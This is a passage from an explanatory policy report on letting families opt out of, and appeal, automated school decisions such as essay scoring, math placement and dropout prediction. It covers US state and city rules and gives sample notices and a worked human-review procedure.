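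Opt-in suits software that can do harm as soon as it starts running. Once a proctoring program has recorded a child's bedroom, an appeal can remove a cheating flag but cannot undo the recording. Families who don't opt in have an alternative, because a teacher can watch the child take the test at school.

### New York City's rules

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, forbade automating most decisions about students. Its guidance of March 24, 2026, sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. According to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*, staff could not use AI to decide on discipline, promotion, graduation or placement in advanced classes, or to write an individualized education program (IEP), the legal plan for a student in special education. Digital Government Hub's *NYC Public Schools Guidance on Artificial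 Intelligence* (2026) also lists writing 504 plans, which set out accommodations for students with disabilities, as a prohibited use. In its announcement, New York City Public Schools (2026) listed grading, counseling and behavioral monitoring as prohibited uses and invited comments until May 8.

The March guidance let students use AI for research and creative projects as a yellow use, meaning one that called for caution. Less than six months later, on September 2, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools that students use themselves, covering its classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrollment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The city made exceptions for assistive technology, multilingual learners and career programs such as computer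 science. Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in five pilots, in at most five classes per school.

As of late November 2026, the policy still bans automated decisions, in broad terms. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, schools chancellor Kamar Samuels tells staff not to use AI for grading or behavior monitoring, or for "placement, promotion, graduation, and other decisions about students." The policy no longer lists discipline separately, but "other decisions" plainly includes it. The policy now states that qualified professionals develop all special education documents, which may leave slightly more room than the March guidance did for a professional to draft with AI.

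The moratorium applies only to generative AI, but the ban on decisions applies to AI in general, which the policy defines as systems that find patterns, make predictions or create content. The ban should therefore also cover a dropout predictor that students never see. The ban also forbids staff to use AI for these decisions, which is stricter than forbidding AI to make them. On a plain reading, a teacher cannot look at a program's suggested grade and then choose the final one. It is less clear whether a school may use a computerized diagnostic test, which the policy exempts from its screen-time limits, to place a student.

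A ban protects children even if their parents never open the letter. But New York has given families little say over the AI it still allows. Schools will notify families about the pilots, and parents with concerns can contact the principal, but the policy mentions no opt-out. The city reviews software for privacy and security but does not yet test it for bias or for whether students learn from it. Officials acknowledged this gap in March, and it remains in the current policy. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others is due to recommend changes in April 2027.

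### Using a tool and being judged by one

Lawmakers use the phrase "opt out" for two different choices. A parent may want to stop a child from *using* a tool, such as a chatbot tutor, or to stop a school from using a tool, such as an essay scorer, to *judge* the child. Even if a child never uses the tutor, software can still score their essays, flag their work as AI-written and label them a dropout risk.

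Most of the opt-outs that states considered in 2026 concern the use of AI. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states by June 10, and 11 had become law. Among the enacted laws it summarizes, only Oklahoma's includes an opt-out. A South Carolina bill would require written opt-in and let parents sue, and a West Virginia bill would bar AI from making high-stakes decisions about students on its own.

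Oklahoma's governor approved Senate Bill 1734 on May 12, 2026, with an effective date of July 1 (BillSponsor, *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734*, 2026). The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* lets parents opt a child out of student-facing AI tools at any time with written notice. The district may not penalize the student academically or deny access to core instructional content. The opt-out applies only to tools designed for students to use, so it does not cover AI detectors or dropout predictors.

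Oklahoma limited the use of AI to judge students, which protects every student but gives families no choice. AI may not be the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement, promotion or other high-stakes decisions. The Act doesn't define "primary." A principal who gave a program's recommendation 40 percent of the weight and four other considerations 15 percent each might argue that the program was not the primary basis, even though it counted more than any other consideration.

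Another clause requires an educator to review AI output before anyone uses it in instruction or feedback, which may be stricter than the legislators intended. If an AI math tutor gives 25 students 20 hints each in a lesson, a teacher would have to read all 500 hints before the students saw them. Districts will probably treat general supervision as enough, even though the clause requires more than that.

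Florida's legislature considered an opt-out bill before the State Board of Education adopted an opt-in rule. An early amendment to Senate Bill 482 would have required parents to opt in (Florida Senate, 2026). On March 4, the Senate replaced it with an amendment that provided for an opt-out, an alternative activity without penalty, and notice before a student received a login (Florida Senate, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 that day, but it died in the House on March 13 (Florida Senate, 2026). A successor died in a House subcommittee on April 29 (Florida Senate, 2026).

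Florida's education board voted on September 16 to make public districts and charter schools add AI requirements to their internet safety policies (WLRN, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*, 2026). Parents will have to opt in before students interact directly with AI instructional tools (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026). An earlier draft, reported in July, let parents opt in or out and set a January deadline for districts (The Capitolist, *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools*, 2026). The version put to the vote, the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, moved the deadline to July 1, 2027. Districts must also tell parents about an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access."

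Florida's rule covers almost none of the systems that evaluate students. It excludes software that does not interact with students and software used to analyze, classify, predict or detect. From July, a Florida parent will be able to keep a child from using a chatbot, but the rule will give them no control over an AI detector or a dropout-risk score.

Illinois came closest to letting families opt out of automated judgments about students. Senate Bill 3735, the Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technologies Rights Act* (2026), would have let students and parents opt out of predictive analytics without academic penalty, ask a human teacher to review any automated grade, and refuse school devices and electronic textbooks. In each case, the school would have had to provide a "comparable analog version." For a textbook, that means a paper copy. The bill did not specify what it means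 for a dropout score, but a counselor could review the student's attendance and grades.

The bill had stalled by mid-May, according to *Legislative Report 104-34* (2026), a bulletin from the Illinois Association of School Boards, which had testified on it. Its replacement, Senate Bill 416, has a similar name, the Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*, but contains no opt-out. The version the Senate passed would require districts to bar teachers from using AI to assign a score or grade for any task that requires professional judgment. The bill passed the Senate on May 21 but went back to the House Rules Committee on May 31, according to FastDemocracy's *EDUCATION-TECH*. At that point, neither bill was law.

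Washington's Senate Bill 5956 would have restricted automated discipline for every student, without relying on an opt-out. It passed the Senate 35 to 13 on February 10, according to the *Senate Bill Report* (Washington State Legislature, 2026). A House committee version (Washington State Legislature, 2026) would have barred schools from using an automated score as the sole reason to suspend or expel students or refer them to the police. Before acting on surveillance data, an authorized employee or contractor would have had to review the data, assess its accuracy and document the reasons for the decision. The House did not consider that version, and the bill, which is not law, returned to the Senate Rules Committee on March 12 (LegiList, *SB 5956*, 2026).

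A district could still borrow the Washington wording if it added that the reviewer need not defer to the software. The summary attached to the committee version includes this point, but the definition in the bill omits it. Without it, an assistant principal could open the data, write "alert appears accurate" and suspend the student.

These differences in wording matter when a school disciplines a student. Suppose monitoring software flags a threat in a student's school document. New York City staff should not be using AI to monitor behavior at all. An Oklahoma principal may consider the alert as long as it is not the primary basis for the punishment. Washington's bill would have required an investigation before a suspension. Florida's new rule bars AI instructional tools from monitoring students' behavior without disclosure, but it does not apply to separate monitoring software.

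### Running an opt-out

A district cannot offer an opt-out from software it does not know its staff use. Purchase records will miss some of it, such as the detector in Ostovitz's case. The district should ask teachers and counselors what they look at before they grade, place or discipline a student. It can then list each decision with the software used, the person who acts on the output and the person who would decide without the software. The list should also mark systems run by the state, such as essay scoring on a state test, because a district can explain those to families but usually cannot exempt anyone from them.

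Oklahoma districts must already send parents a yearly list of every AI tool, with its vendor, purpose and use of student data. That is a good start, but a parent who reads that the district has a "student success platform" will not learn that it helps decide who gets tutoring. A notice should start with the decision. For the honors English example, it could read:

> In April, a computer program will score your child's writing test from 1 to 6. Students who score 4 or higher can take honors English. You can have a teacher score the test instead if you return this form by March 26. You do not need to give a reason. Either way, your child will take the same test on the same day and get the result at the same time.

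The vendor's name and the details about data can go on the back of the notice. The school should send the notice in the languages families read at home and accept the form on paper, online or by phone, without requiring a meeting. It should also confirm each form within a few days, because it cannot tell a lost form from one that was never sent.

The opt-out deadline must leave time to find people to do the work. For a test on April 14, the school might send the notice on March 1, send a reminder on March 15 and set the deadline for March 26, which leaves 19 days to schedule markers. A student who enrolls in April should be allowed to opt out late. In Oklahoma, a parent can opt out of a student-facing tool at any time, so a district there can use a deadline for planning but cannot turn away a late request.

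#### Making the alternative equivalent

For an essay, the human alternative is fairly simple. A trained teacher marks the same test with the same scoring guide, without knowing who the student is or which families opted out. If the scores must come back on the same day, the school has to book the markers before the program produces its results.

Replacing a practice tool for a child who opts out takes more thought. If classmates get an immediate hint after each mistake, a photocopied packet with no answers is not equivalent. The teacher could provide problems at the child's level, a worked example for each type and corrections by the next lesson. The child will still wait longer for feedback, and the school should tell the family this.

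Opt-outs are easiest to get wrong with early-warning scores. If a school uses the score to choose students for tutoring, a student who opts out may also miss out on tutoring. A counselor should read that student's attendance, grades and teacher comments each term and offer support by the same standard used for other students. At ten minutes per student, 12 opt-outs would take two hours a term.

Oklahoma protects students who opt out only from academic penalties and loss of access to core content, so a district could comply while returning scores weeks late or leaving a child out of an enrichment project. A good policy should rule out both, keep the opt-out off the student's transcript, and tell teachers not to treat a refusal of AI detection as a sign of cheating.

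#### Changing one's mind

Families should be able to opt out, or opt back in, until the decision is made. After they see the result, they need to appeal instead. Otherwise, a family could get two scores and keep the better one.

Suppose an essay deserves a 4. The program and the teacher each give it a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 a quarter of the time, and their errors are independent. Each averages 4, but the higher of the two scores will be a 5 in seven cases out of 16, a 4 in eight and a 3 in one, for an average of 4.375. Families who knew to ask for both scores and keep the higher would gain, on average, more than a third of a point for the same essay.

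### When a parent and a teenager disagree

In Oklahoma and Florida, the parent or guardian makes the choice about using AI tools. The Illinois bill would have given its rights to both the student and the parent, without a rule for resolving disagreements between them. Since the school would have had to provide an alternative if either asked, the better reading is that each could have insisted on one over the other's objection.

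Illinois's rules on student fingerprints and other biometric data, as they stood when that bill was introduced, are clearer. The person with legal custody gives written permission until the student turns 18, and the student decides after that. Whoever holds that right can also withdraw permission, and the school may not refuse services to a student because permission is missing.

Under UK data protection law, the rights belong to the student, who can exercise them once mature enough to understand them. Scottish law presumes that a child is mature enough by age 12. A parent who objects to an automated decision about a competent 15-year-old may therefore need the student's agreement.

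Where the law allows, a school can let either the parent or the teenager choose the human alternative for decisions about students under 18. If a 16-year-old wants a teacher to mark her essay and her father is happy for the program to do it, the teacher can mark it and neither of them loses anything. A parent's permission to use software does not oblige the school to use it. The rule also lets a parent insist on a human marker when the teenager has no preference.

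Leaving the choice to parents works less well when the teenager wants the software. If a 17-year-old wants to use an AI tutor and his mother refuses, an Oklahoma school has to follow her written opt-out, and a Florida school will need her permission under the new rule. But neither rule gives her control over every kind of help he receives. He can still ask a teacher for extra math lessons or talk to a counselor, and the school should make sure he knows that.

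### Objections

School boards in Illinois objected that students who opt out of technology completely would create significant challenges for districts. They were right to some extent about devices, because teachers have to prepare and mark paper work instead. Suppose this takes a teacher 20 minutes for each of three practice sessions a week. Over a 36-week year, that comes to 36 hours, or $1,620 at $45 an hour, and most of the cost remains even if only one child in the class opts out. A district could reduce the cost by producing one set of materials for all its schools.

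Opting out of being judged by an automated system can cost much less. Suppose 2,000 students take the writing test and the district trains four teachers for three hours each, at a fixed cost of $540. If 2 percent of families opt out, marking their 40 essays adds $150, for a total of $690. If 20 percent opt out, the total is $2,040. Having teachers score all 2,000 essays would cost $8,040. The Illinois bill combined low-cost rights, such as a teacher's review of a grade, with an expensive right to refuse every device, which made the whole bill easier to oppose.

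Nobody can yet confidently estimate how many families will opt out. No state or district appears to have published a count of families who opted out of an AI tool or an automated decision, and Oklahoma's opt-out right is only a few months old. National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) reports on two polls of 3,055 parents, who split 46 to 41 percent on whether AI helps or hurts. Only 1 percent wanted no screen time for learning. These polls may be a poor guide to opt-outs, because the group campaigns against bans and a parent who worries about AI may never return a form. A district should run its first opt-out in one grade, count the forms, and budget from that.

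Testing officials may also worry that human and automated scores are not comparable. The district can check by having both teachers and the program score the same 100 essays. If the teachers average 4.1 and the program 3.8, opting out would raise a score by about 0.3 points on average, enough to move some students into honors English. The comparison would not show which scores were more accurate, but the district could retrain the teachers or correct the program before the real test. It could also have people read the essays near the cutoff, whether or not the family opted out.

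A child whose family opts out of a classroom tool may feel singled out, particularly if everyone else is on a laptop. This is less likely when a family opts out of automated scoring, because the child takes the same test in the same room and classmates cannot tell. For practice work, the teacher can offer paper to anyone who prefers it, so that using paper does not reveal whose parents opted out.

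Informed families will probably use opt-outs most. If the software makes more mistakes than teachers do, its errors will fall increasingly on children whose parents did not understand the notice or have time to answer it. The district may also stop hearing complaints, because the parents most likely to complain will have already opted out. Better translations and phone calls can reduce this gap but are unlikely to close it, which is a strong reason to have people decide suspensions and gifted placements from the start.

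For other decisions, the district should count opt-outs by school and home language to check for unequal use, as it should with appeals. If families at one middle school return 60 forms and families at another of the same size return two, staff should phone families at the second school before the deadline. If the gap persists and the score affects what students can study, the district should have people make that decision for everyone.

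## Opening an appeal

Most families will not opt out, and those who do may still disagree with the person who decides instead. Both groups can appeal, but *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways an appeal can fail. Before anyone reviews it, the person may never learn the reason for the decision, may get a reason but be unable to check it, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. If the appeal does reach a reviewer, there may be no standard for deciding it, or the person may win and find that nobody corrects the record.

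### The decision notice

A family cannot appeal a decision it has not heard about. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that even people who do hear about a decision often get too little notice, an opaque explanation and no clear way to appeal.

The notice that US special-education law requires before a change of placement is a good template. *Prior notice by the public agency; content of notice*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists seven required items. The district must describe the change, the reasons for it, the assessments and records it used, the options it considered and rejected, and any other relevant factors. It must also tell parents about their legal protections and where to get help understanding them. The notice must be in plain language and, unless that is clearly not feasible,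 in the language the parents use.

For an automated decision, the school should add what the software contributed and what a person looked at before agreeing with it. A notice to the family of a seventh-grader could read:

> September 8  
> We plan to move your child from Math 7 to Math Support on September 22. Your child took a math test on a computer on September 1. A program used the test answers, last spring's state math result (Level 2) and last year's absences (11 days) to give your child a score of 46 out of 100. Please tell us if any of this information is wrong. Students who score below 50 go to Math Support. Ms. Rivera, the math coordinator, saw the score but did not read your child's answers. We considered Math 7 with weekly tutoring, but the tutoring groups are full. You can appeal until October 8, and you do not have to give a reason. To appeal, you can call Mr. Okafor at 555-0142,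 write to him, or tell any teacher. Someone who took no part in this decision will look at your child's work and answer you within 10 school days. If you appeal before September 22, your child will stay in Math 7 until you have that answer. Mr. Okafor can send you everything we used and arrange an interpreter.

The program's name and version can go on the back of the notice. Schools may not want to say that Ms. Rivera hasn't read the test, but without that sentence most parents would assume that somebody had. If a school is embarrassed to say this, she can read the answers before the notice goes out.

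### What the family should see

A parent who calls Mr. Okafor should get the material the decision was based on within three school days, whether or not the parent has decided to appeal. FERPA allows the school 45 days to provide it, but the appeal period in the notice would end before then.

| What the family should see | A mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The student's own answers or essay | The program skipped the second page |
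| The scoring guide and the cutoff | The school applied last year's cutoff |
| The output, with any margin of error or warning | Someone typed 46 instead of 64 |
| Every input the program used | The absences belong to a student with the same name |
| The program's version and the date it ran | The vendor changed the scoring between two groups of students |
| Who made the decision and what they read | Nobody looked at anything but the score |

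The school does not have to justify every point separately. *SoK* (2026), a review of how examiners grade law answers, notes that a candidate has no right to margin notes justifying each point.

Vendors may refuse to hand over some of this. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes a case that seven Houston teachers and their union brought in 2014, after the district used an algorithm's performance scores to end teachers' contracts. The company behind the algorithm said its equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions were trade secrets. The teachers successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge their dismissal without more information.

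Parents who appeal need the inputs, the cutoff and a way to find out what the program would have produced with correct data. They will rarely need source code. A district can require all three in its contract with the vendor. The vendor should also keep the old version of the program, since a new version might score the same test differently. Stewart proposes that organizations keep records for three years and let people test the version that made the decision.

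Vendors have a better reason to protect test questions, because they reuse them. A parent can read the questions at school with a staff member present.

### Why an explanation can miss the error

Vendors often offer a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have changed the result. Suppose a program that predicts dropout gives a student a red label after recording her attendance as 84 percent, when it was 93 percent. The school tells her parents that she would have had a yellow label if she had passed algebra. That may be true, but it gives them no reason to check the attendance figure.

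Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make this point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts. She will discover the mistake only if the explanation mentions that figure. If a program uses 40 pieces of data, the mistake is equally likely to be in any of the 40, and an explanation names three, the chance that it names the wrong one is 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent. The real odds may be better, since explanations tend to name the data that matter most. But Huang and Grote suggest a much simpler solution, showing people their record and asking whether it is right. That is why the model notice lists the 11 absences.

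One result usually has many true explanations, and the school or vendor can choose the least awkward one. Huang and Grote would let people ask the program several questions of their own, with a case worker to help them choose what to ask. Stewart suggests a limit of 50 questions, but for education would allow only limited access or access through a representative. In a school, Mr. Okafor could rerun the program with three or four changes the family asks about.

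Even an explanation that looks absurd may prove little about one student's case. Suppose it shows that a higher quiz grade would have *raised* the student's predicted dropout risk. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a result like this means the program is wrong somewhere among similar cases. The label it gave this student could still be correct.

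They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify changing the decision itself. One is evidence that an input was wrong. Suppose a program gives students a red label whenever it estimates their risk of dropping out above 60 percent. If correcting a student's attendance record lowers the estimate from 64 to 52 percent, a school that trusts the program has to accept that the red label no longer applies.

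Another ground for appeal is relevant evidence that the program never considered, such as a surgeon's letter explaining a month of absences. A student accused of cheating might produce drafts or handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, on average, an ideal predictor makes no more wrong decisions with extra information than without it.

The third ground for an appeal is that equally good programs disagree about a child. Suppose a vendor trains 100 versions of a program that perform equally well overall, and 70 would put a child in Math Support while 30 would not. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this child. This assumes that the inputs are correct and that there is no good reason to prefer the version the school used.

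Freiesleben and colleagues think disagreement of this kind can be enough to reverse a decision. In a school, it is a strong reason to have a person read the test, but it does not show which class the child belongs in. Few districts could get a figure for the disagreement, because the vendor would have to train the other versions of the system.

Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions and found that people won more often when they had access to evidence about the system. Among the resolved cases, people won 101 of 109 when they had at least some access and 1 of 11 when they had none. For people with access, the quality of the organization's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. Four people got detailed explanations but no access, and all four lost.

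Stewart acknowledges that these figures cannot show that access caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases. The disputes fell into seven categories, including jobs, housing and credit but not education. The figures are a reason to give families the evidence, but they cannot be used to predict how many school appeals will succeed.

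### How much evidence an appeal needs

Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to start a review (the *triggering standard*) from the evidence needed to change the decision (the *overturn standard*). They would start a review once someone shows a serious possibility of error.

A child should not need evidence to open an appeal. The school or the vendor usually has the evidence, and a 12-year-old who says "I got more right than that" may have noticed a real mistake without being able to document it. Any request made in time should therefore get a first review.

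Special education offers a precedent for appeals that don't require a stated reason. Under eCFR's *Procedural Safeguards Due Process Procedures for Parents and Children*, a parent who disagrees with a district's evaluation of a child can ask for an independent one at public expense. The district may ask why but cannot insist on an answer. It must either pay for the independent evaluation or request a hearing and show that its own was appropriate. The 60 students in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a university study of AI exam grading, likewise had an unconditional right to have the instructor regrade their work.

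Allowing appeals does not necessarily mean that most students will appeal. The best count available comes from a programming course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where an AI system examined students on their own code. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports 23 appeals against 461 graded results, or 5 percent. Teaching assistants upheld 16 of the 23, at least in part. Students had to state their grounds and could also ask to take the exam again, so a school that asks for no reasons might get more appeals.

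Suppose a district makes 1,000 placements and each appeal takes 40 minutes to review at $45 an hour. If 5 percent of families appeal, the reviews would cost $1,500. If 20 percent appeal, they would cost $6,000. The district can limit repeat requests by allowing one first review per decision, much as special-education law allows one publicly funded independent evaluation each time the district evaluates the child. If the district still cannot afford the reviews, it probably should not automate the placements.

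A family that wants a second review should have to show a serious possibility of error. By then the family has seen the file and the first reviewer's reasons, so it is fair to ask what the reviewer got wrong. Mr. Okafor should help the family write its answer, because otherwise the standard will favor parents who write good letters.

At both stages, the school should have to justify the decision, because it chose the software and has better access to the evidence. For the move to Math Support, it would have to show from the student's work and records that the class is probably right for the child. It could not use the score itself as proof that the score is accurate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the child stays in Math 7.

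When students are competing for a limited number of places, the reviewer should judge a student who appeals by the same standard as everyone else who applied. If two students want the last seat in honors English, giving one the benefit of the doubt takes the seat from the other.

If the vendor has lost the inputs or cannot identify the version used, the school should not be able to rely on the score. Stewart would also count missing evidence against the organization that should have kept it. But the family should not win automatically, because the essay may deserve a 2 even if the vendor has lost its logs.

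### Who can appeal, on what grounds and by when

Families should be able to appeal against the decision, not just the score. Otherwise, a parent who accepts that a score of 46 is accurate could not argue that one test is a poor reason to change a child's class. Pursuit raises the same problem: if an algorithm did exactly what its makers programmed it to do, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can object. The form can offer a few boxes to tick, such as "the information is wrong" and "the score should not decide this," but parents should be free to leave them all blank.

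Texas has useful rules for appeals that are filed incorrectly. Under the Texas Education Code's *Grievance Policy*, in force since September 2025, a district must decide a complaint on its merits despite procedural errors. If a parent sends the complaint to the wrong administrator, the district must forward it and treat it as filed on the day the parent first sent it. Under a similar rule, Ailsa Ostovitz's message to her teacher could have started an appeal in September. The school should confirm that it has received each appeal by the next school day, so that a family that gets no confirmation quickly knows its message didn't arrive.

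Bar-Ilan gave students one week to appeal. That is short for a parent who needs a translation or works nights, and 30 days would be fairer. Texas districts must allow parents at least 60 days from when they knew or should have known the facts, and at least 90 if they first tried to settle the matter informally. Every school should start the appeal period when the family learns of the decision, and should correct a factual error whenever someone finds it.

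Students should be able to appeal too, by telling any adult at school, who then writes the appeal down. *Challenging the Machine*, from the Stanford research center CISAC, recommends that people affected by a government decision be able to challenge it in a way that suits their capacities.

A teacher should be able to start an appeal after telling the family, since the teacher may be the first to notice that a strong writer has received an inexplicably low score. Special-education law already lets either the parent or the district begin a formal dispute about a child's placement. A teacher who made the original decision can ask for a review but should not carry it out.

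One family's appeal can expose a mistake that affects many others. At Bar-Ilan, staff had supplied a faulty file with an assignment, and the AI system deducted points from 148 of 216 students because of it. Only 13 appeals concerned the fault, but the course raised the code scores of all 148 students by 7 points. A school should likewise correct every affected student's result as soon as an appeal reveals a shared cause, and parents should be able to file one complaint for a whole group.

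Anonymous complaints are less useful for individual decisions because the reviewer would not know whose file to open, but they can still prompt a check of the system. If someone complains anonymously that the essay scorer marks down students who are learning English, the district can have teachers read 50 of those students' essays. Texas districts must prohibit retaliation, but a parent who still fears it could give Mr. Okafor a name and ask him not to tell the teacher.

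### Interim protection

If Math 7 meets for 50 minutes a day, a child wrongly placed in Math Support for 20 school days misses almost 17 hours of Math 7 and has to catch up after winning the appeal. If the family appeals before the move, the school should keep the child in Math 7 until the first review is finished.

If the school was right, waiting for the appeal leaves the child without extra help. The school can offer tutoring in the meantime, and the family should be able to accept it without weakening its appeal. Once a person has read the child's work and agreed with the placement, the school should be free to go ahead unless the next reviewer asks it to wait. Otherwise, a family could delay a sound decision for months.

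The "stay put" rule in special education does not quite fit a student entering ninth grade, who has no current high-school math class to remain in. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Child's status during proceedings* (2012), a child whose first admission to public school is in dispute attends the school, with the parents' consent, until the case ends. A district could likewise start the ninth-grader in the regular class. In California, Section 51224.7 of the Education Code already requires districts to recheck ninth-grade math placements within the first month and to offer "clear and timely recourse" to families who question a placement.

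Safety decisions need different treatment because a school may have to act before the decision is reviewed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Placement during appeals* says that in special-education discipline appeals, the child normally stays in the temporary setting until the hearing officer decides or the permitted period of removal ends. If a school sends a student home after a weapon alert, a person should review that decision the same day or the next.

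When places are scarce, the school should keep a seat or two open until the appeals are over, because winning an appeal does little for a student if the class is already full.

### The stages of appeal

Many mistakes can be corrected with a phone call, but a few need review by someone outside the district. These limits would suit an appeal of a placement or a test score.

| Stage | Who decides | Suggested limit | Reason for the limit |
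|---|---|---|---|
| Informal correction | A named contact with access to the records | 3 school days | Enough to compare the records with the student's work |
| First human review | A trained reviewer who took no part in the decision | 10 school days from the appeal | The review is short, and a class moves on quickly |
| Independent panel | Three people from outside the student's school | 15 school days from the second request | They need to read the file and find a date to meet |
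| Outside body | A state agency or another district | 60 days, unless the law sets a different limit | The file is complete, but the body has other cases |

The three days for informal correction should count toward the ten days. Otherwise, a school can delay the review by prolonging informal talks. The person handling those talks also needs the power to correct mistakes. In special-education disputes, the district must meet the parents within 15 days of receiving notice of their complaint and bring someone who can make decisions on its behalf. It cannot bring a lawyer unless the parents do.

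Including the 15 school days the family has to decide whether to go to the panel, the first three stages take at most 40 school days, or eight weeks. In Texas, a complaint can go from the principal to the superintendent and then the school board. If a parent files on September 1 and appeals each decision the day it arrives, the board can still take until January 29 to decide. The Texas Education Code sets maximum times for the district, which can act faster, but the district must give the family at least 20 days to appeal each decision. For summer appeals, any district should count weekdays instead of school days, so that an appeal of a June decision does not wait until September.

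Some charter schools in California have shorter procedures. LA Leadership's *mathematics placement policy* requires the school to respond to a parent within a month. Assurance Learning's *mathematics placement policy* has the principal reconsider the placement, then lets a dissatisfied parent choose a different math course by signing a waiver that accepts responsibility for the result. A waiver is quick and may suit a child who wants to try a harder class, but it leaves the wrong score in the file, and nobody looks for the cause. Parents who already feel confident about overruling a school are the most likely to sign.

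Outside review is the hardest stage for a district to arrange alone. Some Texas complaints can go to the state education commissioner. A Texas Legislature bill analysis described independent state hearings with binding decisions within 60 days, but it gave examples such as sex education and open meetings, not placement. Where no state body will take the case, two neighboring districts could agree to hear each other's final appeals.

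Suppose the seventh-grader's mother calls Mr. Okafor on September 14. He confirms the appeal that day and sends her the test answers and the list of inputs by September 17. She sees that eight of the 11 absences belong to another student. He corrects the record and has the vendor rerun the same version, which raises the score from 46 to 48. The score is still below the cutoff, so the appeal continues.

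On September 20, he sends the reviewer the test, the scoring guide, both scores, the corrected record and the mother's comments. The mother gets the same file and can add to it. The reviewer has until September 28 to answer, and the child is still in Math 7.

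## Carrying out the human review

The reviewer in the Math 7 appeal could finish in under a minute by comparing the program's corrected score of 48 with the cutoff of 50 and placing the child in Math Support. But that would only repeat the program's comparison, and the mother would still not know whether anyone thinks her child belongs in that class.

### Two legal tests

Colorado and California both specify what a person must do for a review to count. Their laws apply to few schools so far, but any district can adopt the wording.

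Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available and relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output." The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The vendor does not have to reveal source code, but it must give the school the system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for a meaningful review.

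California's rules on automated decisions don't apply to a decision that passes the state's test of "human involvement", as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that their everyday decisions pass.

Suppose a teacher opens a 450-word essay, sees that the program gave it a 3, and clicks "confirm" after thirty seconds. At 240 words a minute, she could have read about a quarter of the essay.

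| | Colorado | California | The thirty-second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Can make or change the decision | Passes if she can change the score without asking anyone |
| Evidence | Considers the available primary evidence | Analyzes the output and other relevant information | Fails, because she has not read most of the essay |
| Independence | Does not default to the output | No separate requirement | Almost certainly fails in Colorado |
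| Training | Trained to conduct the review | No separate requirement | Depends on the district |
| Knowledge of the system | Understands its use, limits, inputs and main factors | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Knowing what a 3 means may be enough in California, but not in Colorado |

She should fail both tests, though a California company would have more room to argue. It could say that she analyzed the score and glanced at the essay, and that California's test sets no minimum time. Time is an imperfect guide anyway, since thirty seconds is plenty for a blank page and a teacher can spend ten minutes looking only for reasons to agree with the program. A mark she wrote down before seeing the program's score would be much better evidence that she reached her own view.

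The authority requirement can also assign reviews to people who don't know the subject. National Law Review expects reviews under the California test to fall on relatively senior people, because they have the power to change decisions. In a school, an appeal of a seventh-grade math placement may therefore go to a principal who knows little of the math instead of the math teacher, who lacks the power to change the placement. The district can solve this by giving the teacher written authority over the appeals she hears.

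### The procedure

The Math 7 appeal could go like this.

1. Choose a reviewer who did not make the decision. Mr. Okafor cannot ask Ms. Rivera, who approved the move, or anyone who reports to her. He should not do it himself either, since he has already seen the scores and discussed them with the mother. He asks Ms. Hale, who teaches seventh-grade math at another school in the district.

2. Judge the original work before seeing the output. Mr. Okafor has put the program's two scores in a separate document, along with the mother's comments, which mention them. Ms. Hale leaves it closed and spends 15 minutes on the test and the corrected record. The child answered 21 of 30 questions correctly, and six of the nine mistakes involve negative numbers, which Math 7 teaches in October. Last spring's state result, a Level 2, is a reason for some caution. She writes "Math 7, fairly confident," with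 her reasons and the time. She knows the school proposed Math Support, so she is not completely blind, but she does not know how close the score was to the cutoff.

3. Compare. Ms. Hale opens the other document and reads the scores and the mother's comments, which takes five minutes. The program's score still points to Math Support.

4. Resolve the difference by going back to the work. Splitting the difference would make no sense here, and it is a poor habit with essay scores too. Ms. Hale spends another five minutes looking for anything she missed. The program counts all nine mistakes equally, but six of them concern something the child has not been taught. She keeps her decision. If she had misread an answer, she could change her mind, as long as she could point to that answer. "The program is usually right" is not a reason about this child.

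5. Write the reasons. This takes ten minutes, and the letter should let the family check what she did:

> September 24  
   > Your child will stay in Math 7. I read the test before I saw the computer's score. Your child answered 21 of 30 questions correctly. Six of the nine mistakes were about negative numbers, which we teach in Math 7 next month. The computer counted those mistakes the same as the others. Its first score also included eight absences that belonged to another student, and Mr. Okafor has corrected them. Your child may need some help with fractions this fall, and the Tuesday math club has space.

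   If Ms. Hale had agreed with the school, the letter would need the same detail, along with instructions for going to the independent panel.

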